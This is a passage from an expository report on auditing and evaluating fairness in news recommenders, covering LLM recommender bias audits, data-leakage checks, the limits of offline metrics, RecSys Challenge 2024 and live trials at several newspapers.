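The models' preference for polarised posts may partly be a preference for news. One classifier supplied both the polarisation scores and the topic labels, and the platforms with more posts on news and social issues had higher average polarisation scores. Those topics made up 45% of posts on Twitter/X, 78% on Bluesky and 82% on Reddit, and the average scores were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82 respectively. The topics also made up a larger share of the posts the models selected than of the pool. On a news site, where every candidate is news, the preference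 for polarised items could be much weaker.

On Twitter/X, left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts in the pool, and their share of the selections was 9.0 percentage points higher on average. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4%, and their share was 4.2 points lower. On these averages, right-leaning authors still had more of the selections than left-leaning authors (39% to 27%), although Pagan and colleagues write that the pool's political make-up was inverted. Prompting for controversial posts raised left-leaning authors' share by 16.7 points, while prompting for popular ones barely changed it.

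The political result is based on a small pool of 279 authors. Two other language models inferred each author's politics from profiles and posts, and their labels matched for 63% of the authors. As with other inferred attributes, errors in these labels may not be random, because the words that reveal an author's politics may also get a post selected.

### Separating text, engagement data and identity

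The follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2 November 2026), avoids that problem. It used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had stated their gender, age, race, politics and five other characteristics in a survey. It kept the six prompts but replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with version 2.5. The models received either the post's text alone or the text with account data, with data on the post's likes and shares, with both, or with both plus the author's survey answers. Every setting used the same 100 pools of 100 posts, so the choice of candidate posts could not explain any differences in the selections between settings.

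With text alone, authors aged 65 and over had a 3.5-point higher share of the selected posts than of the rejected ones, while authors aged 25 to 34 had a 2.7-point lower share. The share was 3.8 points higher for left-leaning authors, 2.6 points higher for right-leaning authors and 4.9 points lower for centrists. The two audits therefore agree about the left but not the right. The April labels contain almost no centrists, who may have been placed in the "unknown" group, whose share was 5.0 points lower.

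A preference for a topic can produce a gap of this size. Under the plain ranking prompt, news and social issues made up about 60% of selected posts and 32% of the rest. If each author supplied the same number of posts, people aged 65 and over wrote about 25% of the posts on those topics and 14% of the others. Selecting by topic alone would then give them

$$0.60\times25\%+0.40\times14\%\approx21\%$$

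of the selected posts and about 18% of the rest, a gap of 3 points, although the model never received anyone's age. The topic acts as a proxy for age.

Adding likes, shares and follower counts to the prompt generally widened the gaps. The average number of likes on a selected post rose from 2.8 to 7.8, so authors who already had attention got more. The table compares text alone with the fullest prompt, which also included the survey answers. Its figures are medians across models and prompts, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

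| Authors | Text only | All information |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Centrist | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| Right-leaning | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Republican | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| Highest income group | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| Black | −2.1 | −2.4 |

Most of the change came when the models received the engagement and account data. Disclosing the survey answers added little, but the models received those answers only after they had everything else. No setting combined the text with the author's identity alone, so the audit cannot show how much disclosure would matter to a system without engagement data.

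The prompt affected both the size of the gaps and their source. When the models saw only the text, the average gap across all groups was 3.1 points if the prompt asked for controversial posts and 1.0 to 1.4 points if it asked for popular, engaging or generally interesting ones. Men's share was 11.5 points higher among the selected posts under the controversial prompt, and close to equal under the popular one. Text accounted for 72% of the total skew under the controversial prompt but only 29% under the engaging prompt, where engagement and account data contributed 58%. When the models had all the information, the average gap varied less between prompts, from 2.4 to 3.7 points, so choosing the prompt carefully reduced it less.

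### What remained after controlling for content

To find out how much of the skew came from measurable content, Pagan and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model. It compares the ten selected posts, $K$, with every other set of ten, $S$, that the language model could have chosen from the same pool:

$$P(K)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i\in K}x_i^{\top}\beta\right)}{\sum_{S}\exp\left(\sum_{i\in S}x_i^{\top}\beta\right)}$$

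Here $x_i$ lists the features of post $i$, such as its topic, its length and its author's gender, and $\beta$ gives the weight of each feature. A weight of 0.10 multiplies the odds of selection by $e^{0.10}$, or about 1.11.

Before the controls, 78 links between a demographic group and selection were statistically significant across the three models. Adding topic, length, sentiment and similar features shrank the typical link by 32.8%. Twenty-five of the 78 lost significance, and three changed direction. Claude's weight for male authors fell from 0.10 to 0.04, while the weight for news topics was between 0.88 and 1.03, enough to more than double the odds of selection. The advantage of left-leaning authors and of those aged 65 and over remained significant for all three models. The right-leaning advantage disappeared. (The paper calls this an "aversion" to right-leaning authors, but its own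 text-only figures show them over-represented.)

Style, humour or dialect could explain the remaining links, and the controls did not measure everything, so the links do not prove that the models recognised who wrote a post. The significance tests may also overstate the evidence, since the same authors' posts appear under all six prompts. One setting selects only 1,000 posts, so the gap for a group that makes up a fifth of authors has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

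The sizes of these gaps are a poor guide for a news site. Tweets are short personal remarks, whereas editors even out much of the style in newspaper articles. Neither audit personalised the lists, and a reader's click history could strengthen or outweigh the model's general tendencies. Newer versions have also replaced the models that both audits used. The method of adding one kind of information at a time is more applicable to a news site than the results are.

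### Tests with news articles

Early results with news were poor. *A Preliminary Study of ChatGPT on News Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Malthouse, 2023) gave ChatGPT the histories of 30 MIND readers. Its nDCG over the top ten was 0.31, compared with 0.53 for NRMS. Over 93% of its top five articles matched topics in the reader's history, compared with only 60% of the articles readers clicked, so it recommended too many articles on familiar topics. It also favoured popular publishers. Asking for five articles from popular publishers and five from others largely corrected this when the model could name any article. When it had to choose from a list, telling it to put less popular publishers first helped in the top five but not clearly in the top ten.

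Prompted models have since matched at least one click-trained model. In November 2026, Jung and An showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to five headlines from a MIND impression and asked which one the reader had clicked. With the reader's last ten clicks in the prompt, it chose correctly in 38.6% of 3,000 impressions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 MIND impressions scored 38.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Guessing would score about 22%.

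A model can be equally accurate for different groups of readers and still treat them differently. Jung and An could not compare women with men because MIND has no gender field. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, worked around this by changing only the prompt. They gave three small open models the histories of 300 MIND readers and replaced "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role such as "a senior citizen". They measured how similar each resulting list was to the list for "this user", and scored unfairness as the difference in similarity between the most and least similar groups.

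The unfairness score can be misleading. If every role changes the list almost completely, all the similarities are near zero, and so is the score. This happened with news recommendations when the roles differed by age. Telling the models to be fair cut one unfairness score for job recommendations by 74%, but had no consistent benefit for news. In one case, a model given the pronoun "her" and told to avoid bias recommended mainly stories about women.

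Publisher names can also sway a model. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets, and the larger ones generally had stronger preferences. With real articles from AllSides, the name often mattered more than the content, and instructions to ignore it mostly failed. A left-leaning list may therefore reflect outlets' reputations rather than a preference for left-wing arguments.

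### Whether the model has already seen the test

MIND's articles date from 2019 and its click records have been public since 2020, so a current model's pretraining data may include either. If the data include the articles, or later coverage of the same events, the model's rankings may reflect which stories became important, which a recommender running in November 2019 could not have taken into account. If the data include the click records, the model may reproduce memorised clicks, and an auditor would mistake the behaviour of 2019 readers for the model's own ranking tendencies.

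*Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites evidence that Llama and OpenAI models have memorised parts of MovieLens-1M. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a language model on a tenth of a test dataset mixed with data from six others, including MIND, and built film and book recommenders on top of it. AUC rose in some cases and fell in others. On the book data, one method fell from 0.821 to 0.746 and another rose from 0.721 to 0.771, which reversed their order. Leakage can therefore change which system looks better, as well as inflate scores.

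Jung and An's prompt states that the headlines come from Microsoft News in late 2019, which could help the model recall them. They checked for memorised text only on Upworthy headlines, and only with the 8-billion-parameter model. Without a reader's history, Sonnet picked the clicked article 28.7% of the time, little better than the 26.1% from choosing the article with the highest click rate in the previous week. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that had memorised much of the log should have done better.

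An auditor can test whether a model has memorized MIND headlines by giving it the first half of each and asking for the rest, then repeating this with headlines published after its training ended. A higher success rate on the MIND headlines suggests that the model was trained on the articles. To test whether it was trained on the dataset itself, the auditor can ask for the title that belongs to a MIND article number. A model that fails both tests may still be contaminated, because it can be influenced by text that it cannot recite.

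### A controlled audit

The safest test material is news published after the model's training ended. An auditor could write 200 reading histories of ten recent headlines each, and give each history its own pool of 40 newer articles. Half of each pool would cover the same political events, with ten articles from left-leaning outlets and ten from right-leaning ones. The rest would be ten sport stories and ten on other subjects. The test should use the publisher's prompt, model version, settings and access route. Jung and An found that the same model gave the same answer through two access routes only 64–79% of the time.

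1. Rank each pool with no outlet names, click counts or reader's gender, and run the same prompt again to see how much the lists vary by themselves.
2. Add "The reader is a woman" to the prompt, then replace "woman" with "man". Do this with and without click counts, which fills the gap in the November audit.
3. Assign the click counts at random, so that they carry no information about which stories are better.
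4. Remove the gender and the counts, and add the true outlet names. Then shuffle the names among the political articles, after deleting any mention of the outlet from the text.
5. Run every prompt a second time with the candidates in reverse order, and average the two results.

This takes about 3,200 requests. For gender, the auditor counts the sport stories in the top ten for "woman", subtracts the count for "man" with the same history, and averages the differences over the $n$ histories. If $s$ is their standard deviation, the 95% margin of error is

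$$1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the woman's lists have on average 0.4 fewer sports stories than the man's, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a margin of error of 0.2, the word "woman" would be lowering the amount of sport. The auditor should also report how many articles the two lists share and how many are shared by two runs of an identical prompt. If both pairs share eight articles out of ten, the overlap shows no added effect from changing the word.

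For outlets, suppose the average top ten has four political stories. When the model can't see outlet names, 2.2 of these come from left-leaning outlets and 1.8 from right-leaning ones, so the text produces a gap of 0.4. When the names are shuffled, 2.6 carry a left-leaning outlet's name and 1.4 a right-leaning one's. The names were assigned at random, so this gap of 1.2 comes from the names. The publisher could remove most of the skew by leaving outlet names out of the prompt, but it would have to re-rank the stories to remove the part that comes from the text.

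Invented histories show how the model reacts to a stated gender, but not whether real women and men get different lists. The publisher needs recent histories from readers whose gender it knows to test that. It should have the language model and its existing recommender rank the same candidates for those readers, with gender left out of the prompt. If the difference between women and men in how much sport they are recommended is larger with the language model, the excess comes from how that model responds to the click histories.

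## Testing whether the debiasing worked

A publisher that debiases its recommender can measure straight away whether women's and men's lists differ less. It is harder to find out whether the new lists serve readers better, because the usual test compares them with clicks on pages the old system arranged.

### How logged clicks can penalise a fairer ranking

Suppose a woman follows football, but the old system treats her as a typical woman and leaves the day's transfer story off her page. It puts a story about a fashion show at the top with a big picture, and she clicks on it because of the picture. If the site had shown all six articles in the table with equal prominence, she would have opened only the football story.

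| Article | Displayed | Clicked | Old ranking | Fairer ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion show | Yes, at the top | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Film award | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Storm warning | Yes | No | 3 | 4 |
| Recipe | Yes | No | 4 | 5 |
| City election | Yes | No | 5 | 6 |
| Football transfer | No | No record | 6 | 1 |

A test on this log uses only the five displayed articles. The old ranking puts the clicked article first, so its AUC and nDCG are both 1. The fairer ranking puts it second of the five, which lowers AUC to 0.75 and nDCG to 0.63. Putting football first doesn't raise the fairer ranking's scores, and moving the fashion story down lowers them.

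Some tests add articles that the site did not display and count them as unclicked. The fairer ranking puts football first, which these tests count as wrong, so its AUC falls to 0.60 and its nDCG to 0.50. Labelling each article by whether she would have opened it would reverse the result. The fairer ranking would score 1 on both measures, and the old one would have an AUC of 0 and an nDCG of 0.36.

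A drop in logged accuracy, such as FairRec's 0.009 in AUC, can therefore mean that the new model has discarded real interests, or only that it no longer reproduces the old page's effects. Propensity weighting does not help with articles the site never displayed.

The problem extends beyond fairness. In their paper on the Aftenposten trial, Holzleitner and colleagues cite an earlier trial on the Swiss site swissinfo.ch in 2013 and 2014. A new recommender raised click rates there by up to 35%, an increase that the test on logged data had significantly underestimated.

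### The case of RecSys Challenge 2024

RecSys Challenge 2024, the competition built on EB-NeRD, ranked its 145 teams by AUC on logged clicks. Kruse, Polignano and colleagues (2024), in *RecSys Challenge 2024*, write that the competition "embraces normative complexities", including how well recommenders fit a newspaper's editorial values. The organisers measured the mix of recommended news separately, using each reader's top five from the same 250 articles, but these results did not affect the ranking.

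| Team | AUC | News | Sport | Entertainment | Auto-generated | Share of the 250 articles recommended to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| :D (winner) | 0.892 | 41.6% | 15.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 63% |
| BlackPearl | 0.882 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 36.4% | 5.0% | 32% |
| Tom3TK | 0.871 | 10.6% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 0.5% | 61% |
| axi2017 | 0.869 | 2.5% | 32.4% | 12.8% | 34.8% | 40% |
| hrec | 0.867 | 28.3% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 50.1% | 22% |

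The five AUCs are within 0.026 of each other, but the share of news ranges from 2.5% to 42%. Half of one team's recommendations were auto-generated items. In *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems*, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025) also conclude from the competition that models with similar accuracy can differ markedly on other measures.

In *Recommendations for the Recommenders*, Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek (2024) object that the setup gave teams no reason to pursue the editorial aims. The organisers never defined what diversity should mean for Ekstra Bladet. The logged lists averaged only about eleven articles, which left little room to diversify them, and nobody outside the newspaper knew how it had selected those articles. It was also unclear whether the dataset included everything the newspaper had published, so teams could not compare their lists with the full set of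 articles.

Heitz and colleagues entered a random-walk system designed for diversity. It often found no path from a reader to the listed articles and fell back on ranking the newest first. Its AUC was 0.50. They point out that it beat the leading entries on novelty (how little-read the recommended articles are) and serendipity (how far they differ from the reader's history). However, the organisers' random ranking scored almost exactly the same, with 11.1 for novelty and 0.81 for serendipity. The entry therefore shows that the task suited this method badly, but not that the scoring made a useful, diverse recommender lose.

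The organisers measured the variety in an individual reader's list, using the top five from the 250 articles. One objection, that nobody could measure this because the task asked for a single article, therefore goes too far.

In the challenge paper, the organisers, Kruse and colleagues, acknowledge that a fixed list of candidates misses how the news changes, and that the variety of news a person reads can be seen only over many visits to a live site. In the dataset paper, Kruse and colleagues add that their measures come from information retrieval research and may not match what publishers care about. They set no editorial targets because researchers do not yet know which measures track effects on society. They also doubt that a newspaper could run the winning entries, which combine several large models.

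Heitz and colleagues propose separate leaderboards for accuracy and for clearly defined editorial goals, followed by live tests of the best entries from each. The 2017 challenge had already run live tests, delivering recommendations from 18 teams to more than 900,000 users of the job site XING, according to *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*, an overview of research platforms. Only the top 25 teams from the offline phase were eligible, so a fairer ranking that lost offline for the reasons in the football example would never have reached real users. This is a good argument for choosing finalists from more than one leaderboard.

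### Information that a live model would not have

The top scores also relied on fields in EB-NeRD that revealed how popular an article would later become. The organisers discovered this during the competition but allowed teams to use the fields, partly because a ban would have been hard to enforce. They asked teams to also report results without those fields.

| Team | AUC with all features | AUC without future information |
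|---|---|---|
| :D (winner) | 0.886 | 0.770 |
| BlackPearl | 0.882 | 0.822 |
| Tom3TK | 0.853 | 0.778 |
| axi2017 | 0.869 | 0.802 |
| hrec | 0.829 | 0.809 |
| FeatureSalad (best academic team) | 0.811 | 0.790 |

Without the future information, the winner has the lowest score of the six. These scores don't give a corrected ranking, because the teams ran their checks differently, some on only one model or part of the data. The winner's 0.886 matches the score of its Transformer alone, while its full entry reached 0.892. The scores in the right-hand column may also still be too high, because teams could build other features that a live site would lack, for example by counting how often an article appears in impressions logged later the same day.

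An auditor should check when each input became available, because using data from after the recommendation was made can affect fairness results as well as accuracy. A model given data on which stories later became popular has less need of the reader's history, so its gender gap could widen when that data is removed.

### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | Can establish | Cannot establish |
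|---|---|---|
| Held-out logs | How well a model predicts clicks on the old system's pages | How readers respond to articles they never saw |
| Simulation | What would happen over many retrainings if readers behaved as assumed | Whether real readers behave that way |
| User study | What recruited people choose and think, with their attributes known | What they would do on an ordinary day, or months later |
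| Live randomised trial | What the change caused on this site during the trial | Later effects, or effects on groups too small to measure |

Simulation can repeat the log's mistakes. A simulated reader fitted to the old clicks would click on fashion and not on football, so the fairer ranking in the example would score lower in simulation too. *Informfully Recommenders* includes a simulator that re-ranks the list as the simulated reader clicks. This helps to find faults in a system, but the results still depend on assumptions about what readers would click.

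Logs with randomly displayed items, like Yahoo's, are closer to a live trial. *When Category Means Move* (2026) audits such logs from a short-video service and warns that biased rankings can misallocate exposure while appearing objective.

Publishers also can't work out from past behaviour how much variety to aim for. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that aiming for each reader's past average would not increase variety, while aiming for the maximum could backfire. Its solution is a randomised trial, planned for the newsletter platform POPROX.

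### Ekstra Bladet's live trial

Ekstra Bladet has compared logged and live results for the same models. Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026), in *ZoRRO*, tested a recommender that needs no training. It scores a candidate article $c$ by its age and its similarity to each article $h$ that the reader has opened:

$$r(c)=e^{-0.015\,t}\sum_{h}\big[\cos(e_c,e_h)+\cos(v_c,v_h)\big]$$

Here $t$ is the article's age in hours, $e$ is a vector for its text and $v$ marks its category. The second cosine is 1 if the two articles share a category and 0 otherwise. This setting did best in tests on the log, and it halves an article's score about every 46 hours.

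For six days in November 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned about 460,000 readers to ZoRRO, NRMS or a popularity ranking. All three ranked the same regularly updated pool of 250 popular recent articles.

| | ZoRRO | NRMS | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on logged clicks | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.597 |
| Live click rate | 4.19% | 4.33% | 2.96% |
| News in live top five | 47.2% | 21.3% | 47.7% |
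| Sport in live top five | 27.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% |

ZoRRO did better than NRMS on the logs but worse on the live site. The paper gives the variances of the click rates as $7.7\cdot10^{8}$ and $9.1\cdot10^{8}$, which is impossible for a rate, so the exponents should almost certainly be −8. If so, the difference in click rate of 0.14 percentage points has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so it is probably real but small.

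ZoRRO recommended more than twice as much news as NRMS but got about 3% fewer clicks, which an editor might well accept. Kruse and colleagues suggest that the logs favoured ZoRRO because they come mostly from the front page, where recent stories matter more, while the live recommendations appeared further down the page. They do not report separate results for women and men.

Their work also shows that two versions of the same model can behave differently. When their NRMS ranked the 250 articles from the challenge, 19% of its recommendations were news and 18% were auto-generated. When the NRMS entered in the challenge ranked the same articles, 10% of its recommendations were news and 45% were auto-generated. A debiased model could therefore look better or worse depending on which version of NRMS the publisher compared it with.

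### Click rates and group effects at Aftenposten

Holzleitner and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Aftenposten with about 58,000 subscribers for 34 days, ending on 2 January 2024. Personalisation determined 20% of each article's ranking score. The main result depends on the measure. The click rate rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, a relative increase of 14.6%, but clicks per reader rose by only 1.2%. Most of the increase in click rate came from readers scrolling less and so seeing 11.7% fewer articles.

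A fairer system could have a lower click rate even if readers open more articles. If a reader used to see 22 articles and open 12, and now scrolls through 30 and opens 13, her click rate falls from 55% to 43%. A trial should therefore also report clicks per reader, counted across the whole site. In a 2010 trial at Google News that Holzleitner and colleagues describe, clicks on recommendations rose by 30% but total clicks on the site did not rise, so the recommendations had apparently drawn clicks from other parts of the site.

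Of the recent news trials covered here, only Aftenposten's reports effects on different groups of readers, grouped by activity. The click rate rose by 10% for the least active subscribers, 13% for the middle group and 21% for the most active. This suggests that personalisation helped most when the system had more data about a reader. But the groups are based on clicks during the trial, which the new ranking could change. Grouping people by their clicks before the trial would avoid this. Holzleitner and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work.

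### Uneven assignment at The Washington Post

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial of search results rather than recommendations, but its difficulty with random assignment could arise in a trial of either. The Washington Post assigned 37,561 readers at their first search between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Of these, 26,639 got ordinary results, and 10,922 got ordinary results with an AI-written answer above them.

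The share of readers assigned to the AI answer varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. The period included a presidential election, so if the newspaper had assigned more readers to the AI answer in election week, that group would have read more politics even if the AI answer had no effect. The analysis adjusts for the week of each reader's first search and for the earlier differences between the groups, and the estimates barely change. A publisher can avoid the timing problem by keeping the shares constant throughout a trial.

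### Five weeks on POPROX

Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, tested a correction on POPROX for five weeks from 18 May 2025. They divided 120 American readers into three groups of 40:

- The control group got NRMS recommendations that Sun and colleagues had re-ranked to match the topics each person usually read.
- The second group's newsletters also matched the balance of domestic and world news in the Associated Press's output.
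- The third group got the same balance, and a language model rewrote the previews of some added stories to connect them with the reader's interests.

The typical control reader's list had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.06 from the agency's mix, and the second group's was 97% lower. If the agency's output were half domestic and half world news, this would be like moving from a 67–33 split to a 53–47 split. This drop was almost automatic, because the algorithm optimised that measure. The 93% fall in the divergence of what people opened is more informative, because it shows that readers did not simply skip the added stories. Rewriting the previews made no detectable difference to the balance of what people read.

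Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the balanced newsletters reduced clicks, but the trial was too small to rule out a reduction. They estimate that the odds of a click in the second group were 1.5 times those in the control group, with a p-value of 0.36. This implies a 95% range from about 0.6 to 3.6, so the odds could have fallen by more than a third. The analysis also leaves out the 53 people who never clicked, who would include any readers the new mix put off completely.

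The control group's newsletters also became more balanced over the weeks, so the size of the effect depends on when researchers measure it. Sun and colleagues warn that one-time studies may overstate the benefits of diversity.

Higley and colleagues report no results by gender or age, although POPROX asks subscribers about demographics, partly so that researchers can check fairness. But they report a very low response to POPROX's weekly surveys. Only 28 of the 120 participants in this trial returned any.

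### How large a trial needs to be

Even Ekstra Bladet's trial would have struggled to measure an effect on women. Suppose 7% of its readers had stated their gender and 15% of those were women, as in EB-NeRD and its evaluation sample. Each of the two main groups of about 208,000 readers would include only about 2,200 women known to be women. The margin of error on the difference in click rates would grow from ±0.08 to about

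$$\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{0.07\times0.15}}\approx0.8$$

percentage points. On a click rate of 4.3%, the new model could make women almost a fifth less likely to click without the trial clearly detecting it.

Effects on attitudes can be smaller still. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a live trial of alternative social-media rankings with an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a trial needs

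$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.03^2}\approx17{,}400$$

people in each group. To detect it among women alone, it needs that many women in each group.

A publisher can prepare for this by asking a large random sample of readers for their gender before the trial starts. It can then compare the change for women with the change for men:

$$(W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}})-(M_{\text{new}}-M_{\text{old}})$$

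If women go from 5.0 to 5.3 clicks a week and men from 6.0 to 5.9, the gap narrows by 0.4 clicks. The publisher should report each group's change as well. It should also train each model only on clicks from the readers that model serves. If both models retrain on the combined log, the old one learns from clicks on the new one's pages, and the difference between the models may shrink during the trial.

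### A reporting checklist

The last column shows what an invented newspaper might report after trying to reduce the gender gap in sport.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The condition the system should meet, and the largest acceptable gap, chosen in advance | Sport's share of the top ten differs by less than 2 points between women and men |
| Attribute source and coverage | Where the labels come from, and how many readers have one | Profiles for 7% of readers, plus a survey of 60,000 others, of whom 40% replied |
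| Baseline | The exact model, training data and candidate articles used for comparison | The old model, retrained on the same data, with only the inputs available at each visit |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error that covers both readers and training runs | The gap fell from 10.2 to 4.1 points, a drop of 6.1 ± 2.3 |
| Accuracy cost by group | The change for each group, including people with unusual tastes for their group | Weekly clicks: women +0.1 ± 0.2, men −0.3 ± 0.1, women who follow football +0.4 ± 0.3 |
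| Effects over time | The same measures after several retrainings | The gap was 4.1 points in week 1 and 6.0 in week 12 |

The newspaper narrowed the gap but missed its target, and it lost almost a third of the improvement within three months. Women who follow football gained, women overall saw no clear change, and men clicked less. Editors would have to decide whether the drop in men's clicks was acceptable, and should look into why the gap was widening again before making the change permanent.
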